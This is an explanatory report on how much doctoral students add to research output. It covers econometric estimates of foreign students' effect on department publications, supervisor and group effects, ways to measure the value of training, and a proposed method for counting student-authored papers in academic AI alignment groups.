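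Stuen and colleagues first measured how exposed each department was to each region of the world. They multiplied the share of the university's foreign students who came from the region by the share of the field's students who came from there, using shares from the start of each decade. If Indian students made up 20% of the first group and 30% of the second, the department's exposure to India would be 0.06. A department with shares of 5% and 10% would have an exposure of 0.005, so the same event in India should affect the first department twelve times as much.

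They then multiplied each department's exposure by the size of the event and used the results to predict its total enrolment and its share of foreign students. Economists call such predictors instruments. Finally, they tested whether a department published more in the year after its predicted enrolment rose. The test compared each department with itself over time and allowed for nationwide changes and steady trends in each university and field.

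This method works only if the events changed enrolment. They did, and the statistical test for this gave values above 70, compared with a common minimum of 10.

The events must also have affected publications only by changing the number of doctoral students, which is harder to check. For example, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let American universities own patents on federally funded research, came at about the same time as China's opening. But it would distort the results only if it affected publishing most in the departments that traditionally recruited Chinese students, which seems unlikely.

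Postdocs are a more serious concern, because China's opening presumably also brought Chinese postdocs and visiting researchers to many of the same departments. The enrolment data don't cover them, so the estimate of doctoral students' output would then include some of the postdocs' papers.

### The 2010 estimates

Stuen and colleagues ran the analysis with 48 instruments and again with the four they considered most reliable. These four used restrictions on study abroad in China, Eastern Europe and Russia, and exchange rates in South Asia, the Middle East and Africa.

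| Method | Papers per extra American student | Papers per extra foreign student | Citations per extra American student | Citations per extra foreign student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruments | 0.19 | 0.15 | 5 | 4 |
| 48 instruments | 0.34 | 0.53 | 4 | 19 |
| Four instruments | 0.46 | 1.70 | 14 | 44 |

The figures are for one year. They show the effect of adding one student while the number of students from the other group stays the same.

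The estimates of extra papers are lowest without instrumental variables, especially for foreign students. Stuen and colleagues attribute this to improving departments attracting more American applicants, who take places that would otherwise go to foreign students. Such a department's publications rise while its share of foreign students falls, which makes foreign students look less productive than they are.

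The two sets of instruments produce very different estimates for foreign students. The set of 48 clearly failed a standard check of whether the instruments within a set produce consistent estimates. The set of four passed for papers but failed for citations. That is a reason to prefer its higher estimate for papers, but this estimate may describe unusual students, such as very talented people whose governments had previously stopped them from leaving.

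The division of credit between American and foreign students also looks unreliable. At elite universities, the estimate with four instruments implies that an extra American student reduces a department's output by 0.2 papers a year, which is hard to believe.

The results can also be expressed as an elasticity, the percentage change in output when the number of students changes by 1%. For foreign students, the elasticity was between 0.2 and 0.6, so 10% more foreign students were associated with 2% to 6% more papers. The elasticity for all doctoral students is higher because it also includes American students. Adding the two groups' elasticities gives 0.43 with 48 instrumental variables and 0.96 with four.

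The citation estimates suggest that the papers added by extra foreign students were cited about as often as the average paper. Dividing the estimated citations by the estimated papers gives 35 citations per added paper using 48 instruments and 26 using four, compared with an average of 32 for all papers in the data. Both sets of instruments failed the check for citations, so this comparison is only rough.

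The loss also depends on which students stay away. A fall in incomes abroad mainly deters students who pay their own fees, while a government ban stops scholarship students too. Stuen and colleagues used this difference to compare the two groups, assuming that scholarship students are stronger on average. An extra foreign student added 0.73 papers and 27 citations a year in estimates based on events that affected both groups, and 0.47 papers and 16 citations in estimates based on events that mostly affected paying students.

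### What changed in the published version

In the 2010 estimates, foreign students seemed to contribute significantly more than Americans, but the final article, *Skilled Immigration and Innovation* (Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus, 2012), describes the two contributions as statistically comparable. Stuen's summary of the article puts both at about 0.9 papers per student per year, which is within the earlier range for foreign students but about twice the highest main estimate for Americans.

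The 2010 version gave the diversity of students' home regions as the main reason foreign students raised output, but according to Inside Higher Ed, the published article calls the statistical evidence for this "limited".

In both versions, additional doctoral students of either kind lead to more papers. The published 0.9 is the better single figure to use, but the changes between versions show that it depends a good deal on modelling choices.

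Two features of the data could make 0.9 too high for some purposes. The enrolment figures came from a survey of people receiving their doctorates, so they leave out students who dropped out. If a quarter of students never finish, 0.9 papers per graduating student could be about 0.7 per student who enrols. The 2010 version also counted a paper once for each department with an author on it. An extra student who led to one joint paper between two departments would add one paper to each, and dividing credit between the departments would halve the effect.

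### Losing five students and losing all fifty

An elasticity makes it easy to estimate the effect of a small change. The invented department has 50 students and publishes 100 papers a year. If its elasticity for all doctoral students is 0.4, close to the lower of the two 2010 figures, losing five students (10%) would reduce its output by about 0.4 × 10% = 4%, or four papers a year.

That is 0.8 papers per student, although the department publishes two papers for every student it has. In general,

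marginal contribution = elasticity × average papers per student.

With an elasticity of 0.96, losing five students would cost nearly ten papers.

If losing 5 of the 50 students would mean 4 fewer papers, multiplying by ten gives a loss of 40 papers for all 50. This assumes that the department loses no more papers when the fiftieth student leaves than when the first does. Another common assumption is that the elasticity stays at 0.4, so that each 1% cut in the remaining students reduces the remaining papers by 0.4%. The two assumptions give similar estimates for small cuts but very different ones for large cuts, since under the second, losing all the students would mean losing all the papers.

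| Students lost | Papers lost if each student costs 0.8 | Papers lost if the elasticity stays at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 25 | 20 | 24 |
| 45 | 36 | 60 |
| 50 | 40 | 100 |

Neither figure in the last row is credible. The studies cover departments whose student numbers rose and fell, so they provide no evidence about what a university would do without doctoral students. A department that loses a few students can drop its least promising projects and share out the rest. If every student left, there might be nobody to run some experiments, but the department would also have years to hire postdocs and staff scientists, and some professors might move elsewhere.

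Two of the researchers have extrapolated from the result in this way. Stuen says in a summary that students account for about two thirds of the average department's output, a figure that comes from multiplying the effect of one student by the number of students. In Evans, *No need to ‘staple a green card’ to every foreigner’s Ph.D*, Maskus says that cutting a laboratory from 40 students to 20 would halve its publications. These claims are inconsistent, because if students account for two thirds of the output and contribute equally, losing half of them would reduce it by a third.

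The loss also depends on what happens to the students' funding. At the 2007 costs that Black and Stephan estimated, the money for five students would pay for three postdocs, with some left over. A department may lose fewer than four papers if it keeps the money, and may lose more if it doesn't.

### Group size and professors' output

More recently, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) investigated why professors at prestigious American universities publish about twice as much as those at the least prestigious ones. In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, they combined employment records from 2008 to 2017 for 78,802 faculty members at 262 universities with records of 1.6 million publications and government counts of students and postdocs in each department.

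Zhang and colleagues split each professor's papers into group papers and individual papers. A group paper had a co-author who gave the same address as the professor but was not on the faculty. All other papers counted as individual, including those written with professors elsewhere. They also separated the 12 disciplines where professors usually publish with a research group from the 13 where they don't.

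| Papers per professor per year | All | Individual | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplines with research groups | 1.92 | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| Other disciplines | 1.05 | 0.78 | 0.27 |

Professors in the two kinds of discipline published almost the same number of individual papers, so group papers account for the whole difference. In the disciplines with research groups, group papers made up about 61% of a professor's output.

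In those disciplines, the most prestigious tenth of institutions had on average 4.2 times as many funded students and postdocs per professor as the least prestigious tenth. Group members were hardly more productive at prestigious universities. Zhang and colleagues conclude that professors there publish more mainly because their groups are larger.

Their averages support a slightly weaker conclusion. For each step up a ten-step prestige scale, professors published 0.06 more group papers and 0.04 more individual papers a year. Group papers therefore account for about 60% of the increase, leaving about 40% to be explained by other causes, such as lighter teaching loads.

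Professors who changed jobs provide a better test of cause and effect. Zhang and colleagues compared 778 mid-career professors who moved, matching them on discipline, rank, earlier output and other characteristics. Three to four years later, those who moved to departments with more funded students and postdocs had about 0.9 more group members than those who moved to departments with fewer. This is fairly good evidence that available labour makes groups larger. But in this comparison the researchers measured group size rather than papers, so it doesn't show how much more the professors published as a result.

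The way Zhang and colleagues measured group size also makes cause hard to establish. They identified group members by their papers, so they missed students who published nothing and were likely to find more members in groups that published more. They counted co-authors over three years to reduce this problem.

None of these figures isolates doctoral students. A group member could be a postdoc, a technician or an undergraduate. The count of funded researchers included all postdocs, plus graduate students on research assistantships, fellowships or traineeships. It left out students paid to teach, many of whom also do research. If a group gains one student and one postdoc and publishes two more papers, the method can't show who was responsible for them.

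Professors with more funded labour around them published more papers as last author but not as first author, which fits the idea that junior researchers carry out the projects while the professor leads.

### What supervisors and fellow students contribute

Supervisors and other group members help produce students' papers, even those that would not exist without the student. *What makes a productive Ph.D. student?* (Corsini, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2022) examines how much students' output varies with the people around them. The study covers 77,143 people who completed doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or medicine in France between 2000 and 2014. From three years before their thesis defence to one year after it, they published an average of 2.37 papers each, and 68% published at least one.

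Students with productive supervisors published more. When a supervisor had published about 14 more papers than average in the five years before a student started, the student published on average 0.39 more papers, or 16% of the student mean. Students also published more when their fellow students did.

By contrast, students whose supervisor had already seen more than seven students through to a doctorate published 0.55 fewer papers than students whose supervisor had not yet seen any through. Corsini and colleagues had expected experience to help, and they suggest as an explanation that supervisors give their first students more support.

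Students also published less when their supervisor had more students. Each additional fellow student was associated with 0.12 fewer papers, about 5% of the average, possibly because the supervisor had less time for each of them.

If sharing a supervisor is the cause, the group gains fewer papers than a new student publishes. Suppose a supervisor with three students takes on a fourth, who publishes 2.2 papers during the doctorate. If the other three each publish 0.12 fewer, the group gains 2.2 − 0.36 = 1.84 papers, about 16% less than the new student's own total. The gain is smaller still if the supervisor does less of their own research to make time.

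These are associations, however, and may have other explanations. Strong students may choose productive supervisors, and supervisors who take on many students may accept weaker ones. Corsini and colleagues tried to account for ability by identifying students who had taken part in selective mathematics contests at school, and the results didn't change. But the contests identify only a few exceptional students, so this check does little to account for differences among the rest.

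The variables Corsini and colleagues measured, including field and year, together explain only 14% of the variation in how much students publish. The rest includes ability, effort, luck and unmeasured characteristics of the group. So part of a student's output is clearly due to the group, but nobody can tell from these data how much.

Angrist and Diederichs found no sign of crowding in highly selective doctoral programmes in economics, where students' total research output rose in proportion to enrolment. This may differ from the French result because economics students need less daily help than students who work in laboratories. Angrist and Diederichs also studied whole programmes, where extra students can spread out among many advisers, while the French study looked at students who shared one supervisor. The economics data include the first years after the PhD, so the result partly reflects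 later research.

### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, American policy has made it harder for foreign students to study in the United States, which could provide a new test. *Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2025) lists visa revocations, bans on people from certain countries, and plans to limit student visas to four years and end the permits that let graduates work. It estimates that if the number of foreign graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics fell by a third and stayed at that level, the number of people with PhDs working in these fields in the United States would eventually fall by 11.4%.

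That projection covers workers, but the older estimates give a rough idea of the effect on papers. In the average department that Stuen and colleagues studied, losing a third of the foreign students would mean five fewer students. At 0.9 papers per student, the department would lose 4.5 of its 40 papers a year, or 11%. The 2010 estimates of 0.53 and 1.70 papers per foreign student would give losses of 7% and 21%.

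The loss could be larger today, because foreign students now make up nearly half of graduate enrolment in many of these fields. It could also be much smaller if American students took the empty places. If foreign and American students contribute equally, as the published article suggests, filling all five places would remove almost all of the loss.

Researchers could measure the actual effect by comparing departments that relied heavily on foreign students before 2025 with departments that didn't, much as Stuen and colleagues did. The main difficulty is that the government cut research funding at the same time. If the departments with the most foreign students also lost the most grant money, their output would fall for both reasons, so a good study would need data on each department's grants. It would also need several years of publications, since many papers published in 2026 report work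 that began before the cuts.

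## Measuring what doctoral training adds to later research

Someone who finishes a doctorate at 30 may do research for another 35 years. The training value of the doctorate is the part of that research they would not have done without it. This value is hard to measure because each person has only one career, with a doctorate or without.

### Two futures for one person

In each possible future, the person has some chance of working in research in a given year, and produces some amount of research in the years when they do. Let *p*₁ be the chance after a doctorate and *q*₁ the number of papers per research year, and let *p*₀ and *q*₀ be the same quantities without a doctorate. Over *T* years, the training value is

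*T* × (*p*₁*q*₁ − *p*₀*q*₀).

Suppose a graduate has a 40% chance of being in research in any given year and writes two papers in each research year. Over 20 years, that is an average of 16 papers. If the same person without a doctorate would have had a 15% chance of being in research and written one paper per research year, they would have averaged 3 papers, so the training value is 13. If they were able and determined enough to have had a 35% chance without the doctorate and written 1.8 papers per research year, they would have averaged 12.6 papers, so the training value is only 3.4, even though the graduate's record is the same.

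Studies that follow graduates can estimate *p*₁ and *q*₁. The difficulty is finding people whose careers show what *p*₀ and *q*₀ would have been.

The gain to the person can also differ from the gain to the field. If the number of research jobs is fixed, a graduate who gets one takes the place of someone else, and the field gains only the difference between the graduate's research and what that other person would have produced.

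### Quebec's graduates

Larivière compared 6,596 doctoral students in Quebec who started between 2000 and 2002. In all four research areas, those who had finished by the end of 2007 had published more papers than those who had not. Article-based theses can't fully explain this, because the gap was just as large in the social sciences and humanities, where such theses were rare.

Larivière concludes that publishing improves a student's chances of finishing, but other explanations fit equally well. Leaving early can cause a low publication count, because the student has less time to publish. Able students and those with attentive supervisors are also more likely both to publish and to finish.

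Doctoral graduates who published more as students also tended to publish more afterwards. Larivière grouped 2,319 people who graduated in 2003 or 2004 by how many papers they had published during the doctorate, from none to more than five. The pattern generally held across these groups in health and in the natural sciences and engineering, but it was less clear in the social sciences and humanities.

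Larivière attributes this to socialisation: students who take part in research acquire the habit of publishing and keep it. But selection could produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all students are keen on research and, whatever their training, would write four papers during the doctorate and four after it. The other half would write none during it and one after it. Early papers would then predict later ones very well, even though writing the early ones taught the students nothing.

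The follow-up was also short, ending in 2007, three or four years after these people graduated. Journals are slow to publish, so some of the later papers probably report doctoral work.

Larivière could also find only papers with at least one Quebec address. If a graduate took a postdoc in Boston, their later papers were missing from the data unless they wrote with someone in Quebec. This could hide part of the difference between the groups. For example, if the most productive students average four later papers, but half of them move abroad and only a quarter of the movers' papers have a Quebec co-author, their measured average is 2.5. If the least productive students average one paper and all stay, the measured gap is 1.5 papers, when the true gap is 3. If mainly the less productive students moved, the measured gap would instead be too large.

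### Do good supervisors improve students or attract good ones?

If training matters, people with better training should do more research later. In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2025) examined this for economics doctorates at eight highly selective American universities. They followed about 5,700 people who graduated between 1994 and 2017 and counted their papers in 137 well-cited journals over the next six years. Graduates averaged 1.5 papers in these journals, and about half had none.

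Graduates with at least one supervisor in the top tenth for recent research published 0.69 more papers than other graduates of the same university and year. Those with a supervisor in the top tenth for the success of former students published 0.56 more. These differences may exist only because such supervisors attract the best students.

To reduce this problem, Angrist and Diederichs compared averages for whole universities. If the strongest students at Princeton all choose the strongest supervisors, but the supervisors don't improve them, the average output of Princeton's graduates is the same as if students had chosen at random. If supervisors improve their students, the average should rise when Princeton's supervisors get better. Angrist and Diederichs also controlled for lasting differences between universities and differences between graduation years.

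Most of the apparent benefits were now too uncertain to distinguish from zero, except for that of the supervisors' own research. When supervisors had published an average of one more paper over the previous five years, graduates went on to publish about 0.16 more each. There was little sign that graduates' output improved at universities that hired someone whose former students had been exceptionally successful.

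This comparison could easily miss a real effect. If a new supervisor takes on one in ten of a university's students and adds 0.56 papers to each one's output, the university's average rises by less than 0.06 papers, which ordinary differences between years could easily hide. The comparison also accounts only for how students choose supervisors within a university. A famous new professor may attract better applicants to the whole programme, so the 0.16 could still partly reflect selection.

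Stronger evidence comes from a case where students had no choice. Angrist and Diederichs cite a 2010 study by the economist Fabian Waldinger of mathematics departments in Nazi Germany. After the government expelled Jewish and politically unwelcome professors, doctoral students in the departments that lost them did worse. Supervisors can therefore probably improve their students, but the loss of leading mathematicians under a dictatorship is a poor guide to how much ordinary differences between supervisors matter.

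### Larger and more selective programmes

Research output in these economics programmes rose in proportion to enrolment. Each additional graduate in a year group was associated with 1.3 to 1.5 more papers over the six years after graduation, close to the average per graduate. The students a programme admits only when it has extra places therefore seem to publish about as much as the others.

This is a good argument for admitting more students if a university wants its graduates to write more papers, but a weaker argument that economics as a whole would gain. Many of the extra students could have taken a doctorate elsewhere and published nearly as much. Space in the leading journals is also limited. The eight universities' graduates wrote about half of the articles in the top six economics journals in 2020, so doubling the number of these graduates could hardly double their articles there.

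Stricter selection seems to have done little to raise graduates' early output, which has hardly changed since 1989. The eight universities as a group have become more selective since the 1980s, and the economics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) admitted 4.8% of applicants in 2014 and 3.0% in 2024. Committees may be unable to tell which of many excellent applicants will become productive researchers. Publishing in the leading journals has also become harder, which could hide some improvement.

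### Junior and senior supervisors

Hong and colleagues asked whether a supervisor's career stage matters. They could analyse 250,838 of their 355,583 American student-supervisor pairs. They classed a supervisor as early-career if most of the student's training fell within ten years of the supervisor's own PhD, mid-career if it fell within 20 years, and late-career if it fell later.

Students of early-career supervisors published more and received more citations than students of late-career supervisors, both during the doctorate and in the five years after it. They also had 27.5% higher odds of getting a faculty job in the United States within five years. For example, if 10% of the late-career supervisors' students got such a job, about 12.4% of the early-career supervisors' students would.

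In a few fields, among graduates who got faculty jobs, students of late-career supervisors were also more likely to reach highly ranked universities. In most fields, students of late-career supervisors were more likely to continue working with the supervisor's collaborators, without the supervisor, after graduating. These collaborations may help a graduate's career without making them a better researcher.

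Hong and colleagues matched students on the year they started, their publications before the doctorate, the rank of their university, and their supervisor's publications and collaborations. Earlier publications are some guide to ability, but not among students who started with none. They also couldn't compare students of the same supervisor at different stages of the supervisor's career. Such a comparison would rule out lasting differences between supervisors as an explanation, and they plan to make it with older data.

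The comparison of later papers includes only people who published at least once in the five years after graduating. This affects what the results mean for the value of training, because the comparison measures how productive the remaining researchers are (*q*₁) but not how many people remain (*p*₁).

They also estimated the difference in faculty jobs with and without adjusting for what students published during the doctorate. In most fields, the adjustment reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. The unadjusted figure may be the better measure of what training adds, because if junior supervisors help students get jobs by helping them publish, the adjustment removes part of that benefit.

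### Who keeps publishing

Most studies estimate graduates' chance of staying in research by checking whether they keep publishing. The draft paper *Research careers in Europe* (Corsini, Koenig and colleagues, 2025) does this with DOC-TRACK data on science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine graduates in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain.

The proportion who published two to five years after graduating rose until about the 2010 graduates and then fell. The proportion who published six to nine years after graduating followed a similar path but peaked about two years later. The draft also gives estimates adjusted for field, country, economic conditions, how much people published as students and other factors, and these fell throughout.

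| Year of graduation | Published 2–5 years later (adjusted) | Published 6–9 years later (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 54% | about 38% |
| 2013 | about 48% | about 30% |

The draft presents the fall as a lasting decline in research careers. The adjustment for student publications makes that less certain, because students published more over time. In effect, the estimates compare 2000 and 2013 graduates who had the same number of papers. If three papers were exceptional in 2000 but ordinary in 2013, a 2013 graduate with three was probably less committed to research than a 2000 graduate with three. The adjusted chance of continuing in research could then fall even if the same proportion of all graduates continued.

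Graduates who had published at least once during the doctorate were about six times as likely as the others to be publishing six to nine years after it. Among those who had published, however, it made little difference whether they had one paper or ten. The gap is therefore more likely to reflect who was heading for research than the effect of writing papers, since ten papers should then have helped much more than one. Many of the German medical graduates, for example, were not heading for research.

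These figures probably understate how many graduates still do research, because many company researchers rarely publish. The draft found that a small but growing proportion of graduates who kept publishing did so from companies.

### Independence from the supervisor

A graduate who can run a project alone has learned more than one who can only carry out a supervisor's plan. In *The impact of research independence on PhD students' careers*, Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin tried to measure this independence for 46,774 science and engineering students who graduated in France between 1995 and 2013. They used a language-processing program to convert the summaries of each thesis and of the papers the supervisor published during the doctorate into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then compared each thesis with the supervisor's most similar paper, and treated students with less similar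 theses as more independent.

More independent students were slightly more likely to start an academic career. A thesis one standard deviation more similar to the supervisor's work was associated with a 2.1-percentage-point lower chance of starting one, compared with an average of 51%. Among students who did start an academic career, the same increase in similarity was associated with about 8% more citations per paper and a slightly higher chance of working abroad, but not with significantly more papers.

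Patsali and colleagues suggest that independent students receive fewer citations at first because they benefit less from their supervisor's reputation and contacts. Selection could also explain the difference. If universities hire people who are either independent or outstanding in some other way, those hired despite staying close to their supervisor's topic will more often be outstanding in another way, and their work could receive more citations for that reason.

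Similarity of topic is also only a rough measure of independence. Patsali and colleagues describe a thesis about marine growth on offshore structures that was very unlike the main supervisor's work but close to a co-supervisor's. The student may have had as much guidance as anyone else, but from the co-supervisor.

### What joint papers reveal about skill

A long list of papers written with a supervisor can overstate what a student has learned, because the papers reflect the work of a team. Over four years, one student might join a laboratory with a working instrument and prepare samples for six papers, while others choose the questions and do the writing. Another might spend the same four years finding a problem, failing twice and writing one paper. The second student may be better prepared to lead a project, despite having fewer publications.

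There is limited evidence on whether papers written with a supervisor predict later output as well as other papers do. In the French data, people who stayed in academia published 2.6 more papers over the next five years if they had published at least once as students. Whether the supervisor co-authored any of those early papers made no significant difference. Angrist and Diederichs found that students who had written with a supervisor did no better or worse afterwards, once they allowed for whether students had published before graduating. A joint paper therefore seems to predict later output about as well as any other paper, but neither result shows whether a student's sixth joint paper predicts it as well as the first.

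French students who had published with their supervisor were also 9.4 percentage points more likely to start an academic career. But Patsali and colleagues counted anyone as having started one if they gave an academic address on a paper in the years just after their thesis defence. A student who had already left research would still count if a paper from the thesis came out a year after the defence.

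A better test of skill would look at papers the graduate led, without co-authors from the old group, at least two or three years after graduation. It would leave out some good work, since successful collaborations often continue, but it would show more clearly what the graduate can do without the supervisor.

### People who narrowly did and didn't get in

The studies above compare people who all at least started a doctorate, so they can show that some training is better than other training, but not what a doctorate adds compared with none. Measuring that requires comparing equally promising applicants, only some of whom went on to do a doctorate.

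A programme that ranks its applicants and admits them down to a cut-off would be a good source of evidence. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly the same on average, so any later difference in their research is probably due to admission. Researchers would have to follow everyone from the date of application, including those who never publish, and compare their research over the same later years. Counting papers only from year seven to year sixteen, for example, would leave out most papers from the doctorate itself.

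Many rejected applicants will take a doctorate somewhere else, which shrinks the difference between the groups. The usual correction is

effect of a doctorate = difference in later papers / difference in the proportion who took a doctorate.

Suppose 90% of those just above the line take a doctorate, compared with 60% of those just below. Over the ten years, the two groups average 6.0 and 4.8 papers. The effect is 1.2 / 0.3 = 4 papers for each person who took a doctorate only because they got in. This assumes that people who would have taken a doctorate either way gained nothing from getting into this programme. If the programme was much better than their alternatives, the estimate of 4 papers is too high.

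The test needs many people because research output varies so much. With 1,000 people on each side of the line and a standard deviation of eight papers, the estimate of 4 papers would have a margin of error of about 2.3 papers either way. Few programmes have that many borderline applicants, so several universities would have to combine their records.

No published study appears to have made this comparison for entry to a doctorate. Some of the necessary records exist. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) used all doctoral applications to one university between 2013 and 2023 to study people who change field. But it examined later publications only for applicants who enrolled, so it can't show how much rejected applicants went on to publish.

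Studies of funding show why a cut-off is useful, because simple comparisons tend to favour funded students. In *PhD students’ excellence scholarships and their relationship with research productivity, scientific impact*, Larivière found that Quebec students with scholarships published more and were more likely to graduate, though their papers' citation rates differed only slightly. In *The Effect of PhD Funding on Post-degree Research Career and Publication Productivity*, Nisticò (2014) reports that funded Italian graduates were much more likely to enter a research profession. But scholarship committees try to choose the best students, so at least part of these differences could exist without the money.

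Two studies that used funding cut-offs found much less evidence that funding helps. Chandler (2018) examined 1,114 winners of Canadian doctoral awards in the social sciences and humanities, whose scores determined the size of their scholarships. The study found no evidence that a larger scholarship made people more likely to finish their doctorates within five or nine years. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* compared researchers who narrowly won or missed a Dutch grant to work abroad. It found no significant effect on whether they left academia, how much they published or how often others cited them.

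Everyone in Chandler's study had won some funding for a doctorate, and the Dutch grant paid for a period abroad rather than a doctorate, so neither result shows that doctoral training adds little.

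## Counting student work in academic alignment groups

No published study appears to report what share of alignment papers have a doctoral student as an author. Several projects have counted papers or researchers in AI safety, the wider field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, but none separates doctoral students from everyone else. A careful count for a handful of university groups would probably take only a few weeks.

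### What the existing counts cover

Existing counts of safety papers vary widely, mainly because they define safety differently. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, used a deliberately broad definition and found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. *What holds AI safety together?*, by a team of social science doctoral students, used a hand-picked list of 200 papers that people in the field regard as important.

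*Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring academia's part. It compares leading AI companies with leading universities, using 1,178 papers on risk and reliability, but does not compare career stages.

Estimates of the number of researchers have the same gap. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical safety research at about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022. The university groups on its list account for roughly 130, a little over a fifth. The figures are informal guesses based on team web pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and they may be too low for universities. The list counts ten full-time equivalents at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, while CHAI's *Our People* names 20 doctoral students, as well as postdocs and staff, though some of the students may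 work mainly on other topics.

### Choosing the groups and papers

It is best to choose the groups before looking at their papers, so that the choice can't depend on how many of their students publish. The field-growth list is a reasonable starting point, but it needs checking. For example, it places David Krueger's group at Cambridge, although he is now a professor in Montreal.

The next decision is whose papers to count. CHAI's affiliates include philosophers, economists and a sociologist at several universities, so counting everything they write would add many papers that have little to do with CHAI's students. A simple rule is to include a paper only if at least one author was a core faculty member, postdoc or student of the group when they did the work.

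Some papers from academic alignment groups are not about alignment. CHAI's 2023 progress report lists a paper by one of its research fellows on diagnosing hepatitis B. A written rule could include a paper if its main question is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or how to tell whether they do. Two people should apply the rule separately, without seeing the authors' names, and report how often they disagreed.

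Roytburg and Miller's method is a useful model for larger collections. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check every paper that matched at least one. Of the papers they kept, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. Including ethics would nearly double the number of papers.

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review, because of concerns about quality, double counting, and the difficulty of finding every relevant preprint. Finding them is much easier for a few named groups, which usually list their own papers, and researchers can merge duplicates by comparing titles and authors. A count for this field should include preprints, since leaving them out would miss a good deal of alignment research.

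Two recent years, such as 2024 and 2025, should provide enough papers, and their authors' careers should still be easy to check. The date of the first public version is usually a better guide to when people did the work than the conference date.

### Deciding who was a student, and where

This count, like others, depends on each author's status when they did the work, and web pages can be out of date. CHAI's page, for example, lists one student as having started a doctorate in 2023, but the biography below still describes that student as about to begin the last year of an undergraduate degree.

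The count also depends on whether "student" means one of the group's own doctoral students or anyone enrolled in a doctorate. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, which CHAI announced on its website, has four authors: two who were postdocs at CHAI, one who was a master's student there, and one who was a CHAI intern doing a doctorate at McGill University. It is a student paper only if doctoral students from other universities count. The simplest solution is to report both figures.

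Papers that former students write after graduating may be evidence of the value of their training, but they should not count as student work. CHAI (2020) included its alumni's careers among its outputs, with their publication and citation totals. One alumna, Dorsa Sadigh, had 62 publications, but she had finished her doctorate in 2017 and wrote many of them as a professor at Stanford.

Fellowships, like the company internships discussed earlier, make it harder to say which institution produced a paper. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, supported about 80 fellows for ten weeks in early 2025. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together?* pointed to about 185 papers with contributions from MATS. The study's team agreed that fellows may list their university as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central to the field than they are.

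Researchers can look at where the project began, who supervised it from day to day and who paid for it. If at least two of these were outside the university, the paper should go in a separate category. The acknowledgements are worth checking because they often mention a fellowship that the affiliations leave out.

### Computing the shares

Suppose several groups have 120 alignment papers between them, counting each paper once, and 20 of those were written mainly at a company or fellowship programme.

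| Where the authors did the work | Papers | Student papers | Papers with a student first author | Citations | Citations to student papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly in the group | 100 | 70 | 50 | 1,500 | 900 |
| Mainly elsewhere | 20 | 16 | 6 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Total | 120 | 86 | 56 | 3,500 | 2,500 |

For work done mainly in the groups, the participation share is 70%, the first-author share is 50% and the citation share is 60%. Adding the other 20 papers changes the first two shares only slightly, to 72% and 47%, but raises the citation share to 71%. In this example, a few well-known company papers affect the citation share more than all the work done mainly in the groups.

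### What CHAI's lists show

CHAI's public lists are detailed enough to count student work on a small scale. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) reports that CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers between May 2022 and April 2023. It doesn't give CHAI's total, so the students' share can't be calculated. It also doesn't specify whether "student researchers" includes master's students and interns.

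The report does list the publications of Stuart Russell, CHAI's director. The list has 13 entries, but one paper appears twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper. Of the 12 different papers, six (50%) had a CHAI doctoral student as first author and eight (67%) had one somewhere in the author list. Another four had a first author at Oxford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or the University of Massachusetts Amherst who appears to have been a doctoral student there. Including these students raises both shares to ten out of 12, or 83%.

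Using people's current positions would give a very different first-author share of two out of 12, or 17%. Of the five people who led the six papers, CHAI's page still lists only two as doctoral students. Adam Gleave now runs a research organisation, Scott Emmons works at Google DeepMind, and Paria Rashidinejad, who led two of the papers, is listed as a postdoc.

The share of papers with a CHAI student as first author also depends on which papers count as alignment research. Two of the 12 papers discuss policy, and four others are about general methods in learning, planning and statistics. Leaving out all six would raise the share from 50% to 67% (four out of six), though other people might reasonably count some of them.

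These figures cover one professor's papers in one year, so they are not an estimate for the field. The list also leaves out a workshop paper that appears elsewhere in the same report, which Russell wrote with a CHAI doctoral student.

### How much safety research comes from academia?

A separate debate concerns how much academia as a whole contributes to AI safety. In 2020, one researcher argued that its contribution was large, because many academics who never mention alignment do work that helps with it. The argument started from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. It then estimated the proportion whose work was relevant, which can be written as

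(*c* × *o* + *s*) × *t*.

Here *c* is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, *o* is the share of that research that also makes current systems safer, and *s* is the share of AI research that is directly about the safety of current systems. *t* is the share of all this safety work that would also help with much more advanced AI. To be cautious, the researcher counted each unit of this last kind of work as 80% less valuable than work aimed directly at alignment.

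If there are 90,000 academics, *c* is 90%, *o* is 5%, *s* is 2% and *t* is 10%, the relevant proportion is 0.65%, or 585 people. After the 80% discount, they count as 117 dedicated researchers, about as many as the roughly 110 covered by one review of the dedicated field's work in 2019. But if *t* were 1%, the academics would count as only 12. Nobody had measured *t*, so the argument shows only that academia's contribution could be large.

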